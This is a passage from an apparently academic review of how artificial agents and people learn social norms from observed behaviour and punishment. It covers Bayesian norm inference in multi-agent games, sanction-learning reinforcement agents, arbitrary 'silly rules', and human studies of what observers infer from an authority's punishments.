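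One observation is enough because the partner already knows the plan, how the filter works, and the size and shape of the obstacle. Even so, the swerve may have another cause, such as keeping the right distance from a teammate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the robot check whether the formation alone explains the swerve before it infers an obstacle. An onlooker in a care home rarely knows what people would have done without a rule, so needs many more observations.

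### Rules that everyone is assumed to share

Obstacles and safe distances are not norms, which belong to a group. Oldenburg and Tan build this into the problem by having each agent assume that all the others comply with the same set of norms most of the time, while otherwise pursuing their own interests. They start from a Markov game, a standard model in which several agents act in a shared world that changes with their actions, each collecting its own reward. Their norm-augmented Markov game gives every agent two further things: a prior belief about which norms the others follow, and a cost for breaking norms that it believes in. The agent's reward becomes

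new reward = ordinary reward − expected cost of breaking norms,

where the expected cost weights each norm by how strongly the agent believes in it.

The norms are explicit rules. A prohibition names an action and an effect that the action must not have, such as moving to a square that holds apples and lies in someone else's territory. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the role of cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. Tan had earlier used a similar format in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019), where a robot learned who owned what. People corrected that robot directly, whereas the agents in the Markov game get no such help. The researchers point out that from "Don't, that's Casey's!" the robot can learn not to pick up the mug, that the mug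 is Casey's, and that ownership matters.

They use Bayesian updating and assume that others choose an action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's long-term value, which is lower if the action breaks a norm. Suppose an agent can either take an apple from someone else's land or walk past it, and ignore everything that happens later. As in the experiments, an apple adds 1 to the value and a violation subtracts 1. Without a norm, the agent walks past with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. With the norm, the two amounts cancel out, so the agent walks past half the time. Seeing it walk past therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 0.50/0.27, or about 1.86. Ten such observations would raise the norm's probability from its starting value of 5% to above 95%, the level at which the newcomer adopts it. Seeing the agent take the apple would lower the odds by about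 a third, whereas Scobee and Sastry's rule would have eliminated the norm.

The agents then plan around the norms they have adopted. Normally they collect rewards while counting prohibited moves against a plan. When something triggers an obligation, they pursue its goal and then return to collecting rewards. If several obligations are waiting, they deal with them in order. An agent can follow every norm above the 95% threshold, as the newcomer did, or it can draw a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, follow them for a while, and draw again. Random draws make an agent explore more when it is unsure.

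### How quickly a newcomer learns

In the main experiment, one newcomer joined three experienced agents who held five norms. Each episode lasted 300 steps, and Oldenburg and Tan ran every condition 13 times. The newcomer chose from 68 candidate norms and learned most of the five within an episode. Oldenburg and Tan contrast this with the millions of steps that methods without explicit rules need, but the newcomer had the considerable advantage of starting with a list that included the correct norms and a reasonably accurate model of how the world works.

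The newcomer also adopted many norms that the group did not hold. Precision is the share of adopted norms that the group held, and recall is the share of the group's norms that the newcomer adopted. A quarter of the way through, precision was 47% and recall was 25%. By the end, recall had risen to 83%, but precision had dropped to 32%. These averages imply that the newcomer finished with around 13 norms, about nine of which the group did not hold. When the experienced agents held only one norm, final precision was 6% and recall was 57%, which again implies about nine wrongly adopted norms.

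Some of these would have been harmless. The candidates included cleaning the river at 30% pollution and cleaning it at 40%, and anyone who follows the first rule also satisfies the second. The newcomer updated its belief in each norm separately to keep the calculation manageable, so believing in the stricter rule didn't weaken its belief in the looser one.

Other errors resembled the pothole example. The newcomer sometimes inferred that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% polluted. Oldenburg and Tan explain that regular cleaning kept the river from getting that dirty, so the others never had occasion to move in those conditions. The newcomer also tended to overlook a norm that did exist. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner in apples, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed. After 300 steps the newcomer's average confidence in this norm was only 0.4,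 because it tended to mistake a duty that was hard to fulfil for one that didn't exist.

Oldenburg and Tan say that sanctions would provide both evidence that a norm exists and a motive to comply with it. They left sanctions out partly because designers can often build the motive into a machine, as Oldenburg and Tan did by making their agents averse to violations. Sanctions become important when nobody controls what the other agents want. As evidence, a complaint from an unpaid cleaner would have shown the newcomer that the farmer's duty was in force even though the farmer had not met it. The false ban on moving beside a dirty river would be harder to correct, because nobody moved under those conditions and so the newcomer could not see whether moving was punished.

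*Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024) addresses the same tendency to learn useless or irrational norms. It draws its candidate norms from real medical protocols and adds an outside check, called practice verification, on what the agents infer.

### Whether people reason this way

Before building these agents, Tan tested the underlying idea on people. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 American adults two short illustrated stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal in a restaurant with a tray-return station and leaves the tray behind. Casey sees this and can either ask Bailey to return the tray or say nothing. The other story has the same structure, but the offender drops crumpled paper in the street.

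For each story, some participants estimated the probabilities needed for the inference, such as how likely the norm was to begin with and how likely Bailey was to return the tray if the norm existed and Bailey didn't want to. Tan and Ong put these estimates into Bayes' rule and compared the results with what other participants concluded from the characters' actions. Belief in the norm fell when the actor broke it and rose again when the onlooker objected. People therefore used both the actor's behaviour and the onlooker's sanction to infer the norm, as an observer of the eleventh traveller would have to.

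Tan and Ong compared three accounts of how people think norms work. In the first, norms change what people want and also affect their actions directly. In the second, norms affect actions without changing wants, and in the third, they affect actions only by changing wants. The figures are correlations between each model's predictions and participants' average judgements, with two simpler models included for comparison.

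| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect wants and actions | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms affect actions only | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect wants only | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Wants alone, no norms | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms alone, no wants | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the account in the top row because it has the highest average and because participants' direct estimates also implied that norms affect both wants and actions. The littering story supports this account, but the tray story hardly does, since a model without norms predicted people's judgements exactly as well as their preferred model. Tan and Ong suggest that participants differed too much in how they thought about norms for the averages to separate the models.

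The study is also a better test of how people revise their belief in a familiar norm than of how they discover a new one. Many participants were certain of the norm before anyone in the story acted, so their belief could rise only a little when somebody complied. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the experiment in an unfamiliar setting, where people have no idea what the rules might be.

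## Agents that learn to predict punishment and then join in

People who learn a group's norms usually enforce them too, and each punishment they hand out becomes evidence for the next observer. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built reinforcement learners that start without any norms. In their design, the Classifier Norm Model, each agent observes punishments, learns to predict what the others will punish, and earns a small reward for punishing the same things.

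### From a public record to a prediction

Vinitsky and colleagues had in mind machines that have different owners but must share a space, such as self-driving cars from competing companies. The owners may not want to reveal their cars' goals, but everyone nearby can hear when one car honks at another.

In the simulations by Vinitsky and colleagues, agents can zap each other with a short-range beam. When another agent is within range, zapping it counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. After every step, a public record shows all agents who had the chance to zap, who the target was, what the potential punisher could see, and whether it fired. Vinitsky and colleagues compare the record to gossip, or to a database that every car can read and add to. Because the record includes the occasions when nobody fired, the agents have the baseline that the observers in the Otago group's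 simulated park lacked.

Each agent trains its own classifier on this record. The classifier is a neural network that takes the potential punisher's view, *c*, and returns a number Ψ(*c*) between 0 and 1, its prediction that a zap will follow. If *z* is 1 for a zap and 0 for no zap, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))],

where the sum runs over *M* recorded opportunities. When an agent fires, only the first term counts. A prediction of 0.9 then adds 0.11 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.3, so confident mistakes are expensive.

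Most opportunities pass without a zap, so a network could achieve a low loss by always predicting no zap. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore averaged the loss separately over a sample of zaps and a sample of non-zaps, which gives the two equal weight. As a result, a prediction above 0.5 means that the scene is more typical of occasions when agents fired than of occasions when they didn't (a likelihood ratio above 1). The probability of a zap may still be below one half.

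Suppose half of opportunities involve grey agents and half involve red ones, and agents zap 2% of the grey targets and 0.5% of the red. A perfectly trained classifier would return about 0.62 for grey and 0.28 for red. If the rates were 1.1% and 1%, it would still put grey just above 0.5 and red just below.

### A reward for punishing with the group

On each step, an agent adds an internal reward, Ω, to whatever it earns in the game:

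- Ω = +*α* if it punishes and Ψ(*c*) is at least 0.5
- Ω = −*β* if it punishes and Ψ(*c*) is below 0.5
- Ω = 0 if it does not punish

In the main experiments *β* was twice *α*, so an agent lost more by punishing the wrong target than it gained by punishing the right one, and it lost nothing if it never punished anyone.

The internal reward covers only enforcement. Agents learn to comply to avoid being zapped. A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps without another zap. If the target is zapped again while marked, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for 25 steps.

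For these agents, whether an act counts as a transgression depends entirely on whether the group has punished similar acts before. A mistaken inference about a norm can therefore become correct. An agent may see a few chance zaps, conclude that the group forbids something and start punishing it. If enough others draw the same conclusion, the group will have that norm.

A copied punishment is still good evidence for the classifier, which only has to predict what the group punishes. If an agent zaps red targets only because others do, that is good evidence that the group zaps red targets, whereas someone who carries an umbrella only because others do provides no new evidence of rain.

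### Planting berries and cleaning up pollution

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games. The first has 16 agents and 384 sites where red, green or blue berries grow. Agents can replant a site in another colour. A berry is worth 1 point, but half the agents get 2 for red and the other half get 2 for green. Berries grow faster at a site when more sites share its colour. Under the game's growth rule, a field split evenly among the three colours produces about 123 berries in 1,000 steps, while a field of a single colour produces about 369. The agents therefore gain by agreeing on a colour, but they prefer different ones, and replanting takes time they could spend eating.

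In the second game, agents eat apples, which grow only if the agents clean up one of two kinds of pollution more than the other. Again, the group has to choose one kind of work and get enough members to do it.

Punishment could help with both problems if agents zapped those who didn't work and those who did the wrong work. But they would have to agree on which work was wrong. *Normative Modules* (2024) explains that third-party punishment turns a cooperation problem into one of coordinating whom to punish.

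The games make violations easy to see. An agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned, and eating can turn it grey, so a grey agent has probably been eating without working. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to scolding a child with chocolate all over their face for stealing a cookie, without having seen the theft. The classifier's only input is a single image, so it could not learn a norm against an act that left no visible trace.

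The researchers ran the berry game 20 times and the pollution game 10 times. In the berry game with the Classifier Norm Model, the most common berry colour covered more than half the field on average, and the group earned more than agents without the model. In the pollution game, agents with the model favoured one kind of pollution and earned considerably more than those without it. These totals include the penalty for being zapped and leave out the internal rewards, so agents could not have raised them just by zapping in line with their predictions.

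The agents earned more even though they zapped each other about as often as before in the berry game and more often in the pollution game. They did, however, change whom they targeted. In the berry game, they became more likely to zap free-riders or agents planting the second most common colour than agents planting the dominant one.

Some of these zaps had nothing to do with norms, because agents also zap rivals to drive them away from food. These zaps are still recorded as disapproval, and the classifier has no way to filter them out. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the first pattern the classifier learned may have been as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

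### Public and private sanctions

To find out whether agents need the public record, Vinitsky and colleagues trained each classifier on only the sanctions its own agent had seen. They ran this version ten times, in the pollution game only. These groups did better than groups without a classifier but worse than groups with the public record.

The researchers think agents learn the norm less accurately on their own because they see far fewer sanctions. That is plausible, but a public record also gives everyone the same examples, while agents that rely on their own experience may draw different conclusions and punish each other for different things. The experiment can't separate these two effects. A follow-up could do so by giving every agent the same sample of the public record, with only as many sanctions as an agent would see on its own.

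In another test in this game, the researchers set both *α* and *β* to 0.9. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now gain by zapping against its own prediction if that won it an extra apple. Groups with the model earned slightly less than with the usual settings but still more than groups without it. The results depend more on how long the classifier trains than on these two values, and the researchers had to stop its training partway through because the gains otherwise faded.

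### How a group settles on berries that nobody prefers

At the start of training, the agents act more or less at random and by chance zap some colours slightly more often than others. The classifier turns this small difference into a yes or a no, as it did with rates of 1.1% and 1%. Agents then earn a reward for zapping the colour that was zapped slightly more often and receive a penalty for zapping the other. This widens the difference in the next stretch of the record, which makes the classifier more confident. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, and it resembles a punishment cascade among people.

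The process magnifies whatever pattern comes first, good or bad. In some runs, agents happened to plant many blue berries early on and punished those who planted nothing, and the group settled on blue, which is nobody's favourite. A blue berry gives every agent 1 point. If the whole field were red instead, half the agents would get 2 points for each berry and the rest would still get 1.

A single agent can't easily bring about this change. If it replants ten sites in red, each grows berries at about 1/37 the rate of a blue site, and meanwhile other agents zap it for being red.

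The blue norm is still much better for the group than no agreement, although a red or green norm would be better still. If everyone eats an equal share of each colour, the growth rule gives the group about 369 points in 1,000 steps from an all-blue field, 164 from an even mixture, and 553 from an all-red or all-green field. Late in training, a few groups drifted slightly away from blue, perhaps because no agent preferred it.

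These experiments show norms forming among agents that all learn together, over hundreds of millions of steps. They don't test whether a newcomer could learn an established norm from the record of past punishments, or how quickly.

### Adding a rule that serves no purpose

The blue norm helps the berries grow, but groups also enforce norms whose content has no material effect. These are called arbitrary rules, or "silly rules". Many dress codes and food taboos seem to be examples. Arbitrary rules are convenient for experiments because agents can't already know them. Wynn and colleagues, for example, tested language models on made-up norms such as writing more than 400 words. But arbitrary rules also raise the question of why a group would spend effort enforcing them.

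Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that an arbitrary rule can help a group learn to enforce its useful ones. They use "spurious normativity" to mean arbitrary norms that the group does enforce, not norms that an observer infers by mistake. In a summary on DeepMind's website, they describe these as norms whose violation has no immediate material consequence beyond the social one.

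In their simulation, eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours, worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats one, every further berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, so it is very hard to learn by trial and error which one caused the drop.

Köster and colleagues trained separate populations of 12 agents under three sets of rules. The first had no taboos, the second made eating a pink berry taboo, and the third added a taboo on eating a particular harmless berry. Eating a taboo berry marks an agent with a colour that the other agents can see but it can't. An agent that zaps another loses 20 points, and its target loses 35. If the target is marked, the agent that zapped it also receives 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears. The group therefore loses 20 points in total when an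 agent punishes a marked target, and 55 when the target is unmarked.

Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the pink berry. Agents with either set of taboos did, because the zap came soon after they ate it, while the poison took effect much later. The groups with taboos eventually earned more reward than the groups without them, even after all the reward they lost to punishment.

The groups with the additional, pointless taboo were poisoned least and, for part of the training, earned the most. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, they found that these groups earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods than groups with only the pink taboo. The difference in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correcting for the ten comparisons. So the extra taboo sped up learning but didn't permanently increase the groups' earnings.

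Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn. Agents first stop zapping unmarked agents, then get better at catching marked ones, and only then begin to avoid taboo berries. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives agents more practice in punishing. This skill carries over because chasing and zapping a marked agent is the same whichever berry it ate. Agents still have to learn separately which berries to avoid, but they learn this faster when punishment is quick and reliable. Later in training, groups with two taboos ate fewer taboo berries in total than groups with one.

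To test what individual agents had learned, the researchers put each one in a room containing only a single berry or a marked agent. Those trained with the extra taboo were quicker to zap the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the pink berry. The researchers also compared populations trained under the same rules. Among the 15 with only the pink taboo, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later, with a correlation of −0.79. Among the 15 with the extra taboo, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

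In an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), some populations with only the pink taboo relapsed into widespread zapping of unmarked agents, but none with both taboos did. The extra taboo also tended to help more, though not consistently, when there were more kinds of berry or the poison took longer to act.

Enforcement transfers unusually easily from one norm to another in the simulation because both taboos produce the same mark, so a punisher never has to work out what the offender did. In real life, someone who knows how to rebuke a queue-jumper may not notice that a guest is wearing the wrong colour to a funeral. The experimenters also supplied the rules and a generous reward for enforcing them, and they acknowledge that they did not show how either would arise. If the benefit comes from practice, a group might get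 it without punishing harmless acts, but the experiment had no condition that gave agents extra practice without a second taboo.

### What arbitrary rules reveal about enforcement

Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) had already argued in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* that arbitrary rules benefit groups, but for a different reason. They proposed that these rules help members find out whether others will enforce the important rules.

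The main example comes from ethnographers' accounts of the Awá, a people in Brazil who spend hours a day making arrows. The men normally use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke, which has no apparent effect on how well they fly. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out what makes an arrow fly would probably leave out the smoke and the dark feathers. But the men mock one of their group who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much longer than everyone else's. The mockery is the better evidence that these practices are norms and not just habits or inefficient craftsmanship.

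Someone who has just joined such a group may know its rules but not whether anyone will enforce them. That affects decisions such as whether to trade with strangers or leave belongings unattended. Seeing whether anyone objects to the wrong feathers is a much less harmful way to find out than being the victim of a theft that nobody punishes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this argument with groups of 100 members. Some members punish every violation and the rest punish none. In each interaction, one member is the potential victim of a violation and another is a bystander. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 point otherwise. If the rule is arbitrary, the victim neither gains nor loses. Membership is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of the members are punishers, ignoring the small loss that punishers take to signal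 that they will punish. Members may leave at any time.

Members estimate the share of punishers as *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the number of punishers they have counted and *b* the number of non-punishers. Each member's counts start with imaginary observations that represent their initial belief. Someone who starts with 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers estimates the share at 60%, and meeting one more non-punisher lowers this only to 59%. Someone who starts with 1.2 and 0.8 also estimates 60%, but the same encounter lowers the estimate to 40%, which is too low for membership to be worthwhile.

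Arbitrary rules add interactions without replacing any of the important ones. If nine in ten interactions involve arbitrary rules, members see ten bystanders for every interaction in which they have something at stake. The researchers prove that if signalling is free and nearly all interactions involve arbitrary rules, members lose almost nothing by being uncertain about the share of punishers.

They then simulated 1,000 groups for each combination of settings. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was already fairly sure of this, arbitrary rules only reduced members' payoffs, and groups with many of them shrank and collapsed more often. When members instead started with the weak belief of 1.2 to 0.8, and signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups in which nine in ten interactions were arbitrary still existed after 250 important interactions per member, with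 an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer arbitrary rules lost most of their members before they stabilised. When only 40% of members were punishers, so that members were better off leaving, groups with many arbitrary rules broke up sooner.

The argument depends on the same people enforcing both kinds of rule, and the model guarantees this by making every punisher enforce every rule. If people who object to bright feathers were no more likely than others to object to theft, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and an observer who watched them enforce the feather rule would learn nothing about whether theft is punished.

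It also depends on members seeing who would enforce an arbitrary rule. In the model, punishers announce themselves before anyone has broken a rule. Real observers often have to wait for a violation, and people may rarely break arbitrary rules. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) found that 55–70% of participants in its baseline experiments obeyed an arbitrary rule at a cost to themselves, even though they were alone and anonymous and breaking it would have hurt nobody. The agents in the berry simulation, by contrast, avoided the harmless taboo berry only because others punished them for eating it.

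Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also describe two mistakes an AI system might make if it didn't distinguish arbitrary rules from important ones. It might expect both kinds to vary equally from place to place, although a dress code can change for no reason and a rule against dangerous driving probably won't. It might also treat every rule that people enforce as equally important to them. This does no harm while the system can comply with all of them. But if a care robot is short of time, it should neglect a rule about who sits in which chair before it neglects one about medication. The robot can't judge a rule's importance by the severity of the punishment, because breaking an arbitrary rule may also be punished severely. The Awá man with the bright feathers is also the only man who doesn't socialise with the rest of the village.

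## What people conclude when they see someone punished

A severe punishment may mean that an act was very wrong, but it may also mean that the punisher is harsh, biased or seeking personal gain. Radkani and colleagues describe how people disagreed about some universities' decisions in the spring of 2024 to suspend students who had protested on campus. Some onlookers concluded that the protests had broken campus norms and that university leaders were being fair. Others concluded that the leaders were biased against the students' views, and thought no worse of the protests. People also disagreed about leaders who chose not to punish.

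Radkani and colleagues explain these reactions with a single model, which assumes that human observers ask why this authority would punish this act. The Bayesian observer that Cranefield and colleagues built for software agents instead treats stray punishments as noise with a fixed probability.

### Working backwards from the punisher's choice

Their model uses inverse planning, which means inferring someone's beliefs and motives by asking which of them would make the observed action a sensible choice. The observer imagines an authority who has caught somebody doing something and must choose a response *p*, which may be to do nothing. Leaving out two scaling constants, the value of each response to the authority is

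*U*(*p*) = *b* × *T*(*p*) + *j* × *J*(*p*) + *s* × *S*(*p*).

*T* is the effect on the target. It is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative for harsher punishments. The weight *b* is the authority's bias, which is positive if the authority wants to protect the target and negative if it wants to hurt them. *S* is what the authority personally gains or loses by the response, and *s* is the authority's selfishness.

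*J* measures how well the response fits the offence, and *j* is how much the authority cares about that fit. To calculate *J*, the observer first gives the response a harshness score, which rises with the harm to the target and falls with the wrongness of the act. When the score is zero, the response is proportionate and *J* is at its maximum of zero. *J* falls as the response becomes too lenient or too harsh, and a constant sets how much excess harshness counts compared with leniency.

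The authority chooses each response with probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where a higher *β* means the authority more reliably picks the best option. The observer then uses Bayes' rule to simultaneously update beliefs about how wrong the act is and how biased, just and selfish the authority is.

Suppose an authority can only punish harshly or do nothing, has nothing to gain, and is neutral towards the target. If the authority cares about justice, let the fitting response be worth 2.2 more than the other, with *β* set to 1. Since exp(2.2) is about 9, this authority punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones. An authority who is indifferent to justice punishes half of each. The table shows what observers conclude from seeing one punishment if they start at 50% on anything they are unsure about.

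| What the observer is already sure of | Probability that the act is wrong | Probability that the authority cares about justice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 50% |
| The authority cares about justice | 90% | – |
| The authority is indifferent | 50% | – |
| The act is wrong | – | 64% |
| The act is harmless | – | 17% |

Observers who trust an authority take its punishment as evidence about the act, while those who already have firm views about the act use the punishment to judge the authority. After seeing the punishment, even an observer who started with no firm views has connected beliefs about the act and the authority. If they later learned that the act was harmless, their confidence in the authority would drop from 50% to 17%.

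### When observers learn about the act, and when they blame the authority

To test the model, Radkani and colleagues needed to control what participants believed beforehand, so they invented villages with unfamiliar customs. In one story, Paji, who is in charge, catches Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated the wrongness of daxing and Paji's concern for justice, bias and selfishness on seven-point scales, once before learning Paji's response and again for each of the three possible responses.

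The 358 people in study 1 each read six such stories. Depending on the story, the researchers described the authority as caring or not particularly caring about justice, described the act as wrong, somewhat wrong or not wrong, or gave neither description.

When participants knew only that the authority cared about justice, they rated a punished act about 1.3 points more wrong than one the authority ignored. They also rated an act 0.6 points more wrong after harsh punishment than after mild punishment. When the authority did not particularly care about justice, the difference in ratings between punished and ignored acts shrank by 0.6 points. Radkani and colleagues say that punishment failed to communicate wrongness in this condition, but by their estimates about half of the effect remained. Participants may have assumed that even a fairly unjust authority seldom punishes for no reason.

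Participants who already believed the act was wrong rated an authority who punished it 2.2 points more concerned with justice than one who did nothing. Those who believed the act was harmless rated the punishing authority about 1.5 points less concerned with justice. Participants also suspected that an authority who punished an act they considered harmless was biased against the target, and that one who ignored an act they considered wrong was showing favouritism. In an earlier version of the experiment with 100 participants, Radkani and colleagues found that opinions of the authority changed most when the authority did not punish a very harmful act.

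Real disputes can follow the same pattern. Radkani and colleagues cite research on music file sharing from the early 2000s, in which young adults who had never shared files judged it more unethical when they learned of heavier proposed sanctions, while those who had shared files judged it less unethical. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025), which covers five experiments, links agreement with a punished act to a lower opinion of the punisher and less willingness to obey the law.

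An act can be wrong because it does harm or only because the group forbids it. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2019), in *Crime Because Punishment?*, report that people who learn that an act is punished tend to infer that it is harmful, not just forbidden. Learning what is socially normal also affected people's moral judgements in their experiments, but punishment was the more effective signal of harm. The inference is usually reasonable, since people punish harmful acts more severely, but it fails for arbitrary rules. For example, someone who saw the Awá mock a man for his bright feathers might conclude that bright feathers spoil the hunt.

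People can also infer too much from the absence of punishment. Bregant and colleagues describe an earlier study in which children aged five to eight imagined a world where nobody ever punished thieves. The children overwhelmingly said that stealing there was not bad.

### Allies, rivals and personal gain

In study 2, Radkani and colleagues also told the 535 participants whether the authority and the target were allies, competitors or neither. When participants were unsure how wrong the act was, they learned more when an ally punished the target than when a competitor did, and more when a competitor did nothing than when an ally did nothing. The effect was clear when participants knew nothing about the authority's sense of justice, but only marginal (*p* = 0.057) when they knew that the authority was just.

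The formula shows why. The just authority in the example above punishes wrong acts 90% of the time and harmless acts 10% of the time, so a punishment multiplies the odds that the act was wrong by 9. If the authority is the target's ally and loses 1.1 units of value by hurting a friend, it punishes a wrong act 75% of the time and a harmless one less than 4% of the time, and this likelihood ratio rises to 21. If the authority is a competitor who gains 1.1 units by hurting the target, the probabilities are 96% and 25%, and the ratio is only 3.9. The two ratios swap when the authority does not punish, so a competitor's restraint is strong evidence that the act is harmless, multiplying the odds by 21.

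Study 3, with 361 participants, varied whether punishing harmed the authority's interests, served them or did neither. Participants thought an authority less selfish for acting against its own interest, whether by punishing at a loss or by forgoing a punishment that would have benefited it. They also thought an authority more selfish if its response was unjust, even after taking the gains and losses into account. The model did not reproduce this last effect, and Radkani and colleagues suggest that people's ideas of selfishness and justice overlap more than the formula allows.

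The researchers tested the model on cases it had not been fitted to. They fitted it to five of the stories in study 1 and predicted the sixth, then fitted it to study 1 alone and predicted studies 2 and 3. The table gives correlations between the predicted and actual changes in belief. The last column gives the correlation for the better of two simple regressions, one using only the harm to the target and the other adding the punisher's gain or loss.

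| Belief about | Held-out stories, study 1 | Studies 2 and 3 | Simple regression, studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the act | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Authority's concern for justice | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Authority's bias | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Authority's selfishness | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The second column is the harder test, because the held-out stories in study 1 had the same structure as the others. The low figure for selfishness in study 1 is unsurprising, since the authority there had nothing to gain or lose. The model's advantage over the regressions is good evidence that people consider the act and the authority together. But each data point is an average over many participants, so the correlations do not show how well the model predicts what any one person will conclude. Participants also judged all three responses to the same act, which probably made them compare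 the responses more carefully than a bystander would.

### The same four punishments in two divided societies

If observers' conclusions depend on what they already believe, repeated punishment might not bring them to agree. Study 4 tested this with three groups. The researchers told 57 people that daxing was harmful and wrong, and 56 people that it was harmless. A third group of 52 did not know whether daxing was wrong but believed the authority was just. All three groups then read that the authority had harshly punished a different person for daxing on each of four days.

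Radkani and colleagues combined the groups into two imaginary societies, using the first group in both. One society consisted of people who thought daxing was wrong and people who trusted the authority. After four punishments, both groups thought that daxing was wrong and that the authority was just. Their average beliefs differed by only 0.05 points on the wrongness of daxing and 0.3 points on the authority's concern for justice.

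In the other society, some people thought daxing was wrong and others thought it was harmless, and nobody knew anything about the authority's motives. After the same four punishments, the two groups were still 2.0 points apart on daxing, and the punishments had also left them 1.7 points apart on how much the authority cared about justice.

The simple example with two kinds of authority gives the same result. After four punishments, an observer who is sure that the act is wrong puts the probability that the authority cares about justice at 91%, while one who is sure that the act is harmless puts it at about 0.2%. Both have updated correctly, and further punishments would drive them further apart. An observer who is sure that the authority cares about justice but unsure whether the act is wrong ends up agreeing with the first observer, with more than 99.9% confidence that the act is wrong.

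The people in these societies never met or argued, and the researchers had created their disagreement. But the researchers found a comparable division among the participants in study 1. Before any punishment, people who scored higher on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which measures deference to authority and a desire for conformity, tended to rate the authority as more just and the act as more wrong. These differences persisted after a harsh punishment of a somewhat wrong act. When the researchers simulated four more punishments with the model, the differences persisted or grew.

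All four studies recruited English-speaking adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific, and people elsewhere may reason differently. Participants reported beliefs about imaginary villages but did not have to act on those beliefs, and someone who says that daxing is wrong might still dax. Participants also had no loyalties in these villages and no history with the authority, so real divisions may be harder to overcome.

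Each story had a single authority, whereas in an ordinary group several people may react to an offence. When one person does all the punishing, that person's indifference to justice could explain every punishment. In the example, an observer who starts out unsure about both the act and the authority should put the odds that the act is wrong at about 11 to 1 after four punishments by the same authority, but at about 30 to 1 after punishments by four authorities acting independently.

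### Victims and punishers with something to gain

Study 3 could not show whether a punisher's self-interest weakens what observers learn about the act, because its participants already had firm beliefs about the act. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are more informative. In them, a third party's rebuke influenced students more than a victim's did.

In the second experiment, students learned how people had reacted when a dictator kept 8 yuan out of 10. Half the students read that most victims had paid 1 yuan to reduce the dictator's earnings by 3 yuan, and the other half read that most third parties had done so. The students then decided how many of ten lottery tickets to give someone else. Those who had read about third parties gave 4.6 tickets on average, compared with 4.1 among those who had read about victims. They also expected others to give more (4.0 tickets, compared with 3.5).

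In both experiments, students' giving was related to how much they thought others would give. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, what students thought others would approve of made no clear difference to their giving. This suggests that third-party punishment influences observers mainly by making selfishness seem less common. But the experiments did not vary these expectations separately, and generous people may expect others to be generous.

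Inverse planning could explain the difference between victims and third parties, since a victim may want revenge whether or not a norm exists. Chen and colleagues propose much the same explanation but did not ask students what they thought the punisher's motive was.

*Norm-signalling punishment* (Nosenzo, Xiao and Xue, 2022) varied the motive more directly in an online experiment with 883 people in Britain. Groups of three played a game in which one player, the agent, chose between two projects. The communal project paid everyone £8. The exclusive project paid £12 each to the agent and one other player, and £6 to the third. Before the agent chose, another player, the principal, could impose a £2 fee on both players who would benefit from the exclusive project.

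In one version, the exclusive project left out the principal, so the fee could serve the principal's own interests. In the other, the project left out a bystander, and the principal would have to pay the fee along with the agent. The agent had the same payoffs in both versions and always earned more from the exclusive project, even with the fee.

Nosenzo and colleagues asked players who did not yet know their roles to rate how appropriate each project was on a five-point scale. In the self-serving version, players rated the communal project 1.75 points more appropriate than the exclusive one when there was no fee, but only 0.73 points more when there was one. In the bystander version, the gap hardly changed, from 1.44 to 1.38. Players also guessed what other people found appropriate. In these guesses, the gap fell from 1.76 to 0.62 with the fee in the self-serving version and rose from 1.11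 to 1.41 in the bystander version.

Agents' choices followed a similar pattern. With the self-serving fee, 47.9% chose the communal project, compared with 47.2% without a fee. The share barely changed because the fee led 14.1% of agents to switch to the communal project and 13.4% to switch away from it. When the fee protected a bystander, the share choosing the communal project rose from 38.5% to 55.4%, and only 4.1% of agents switched away.

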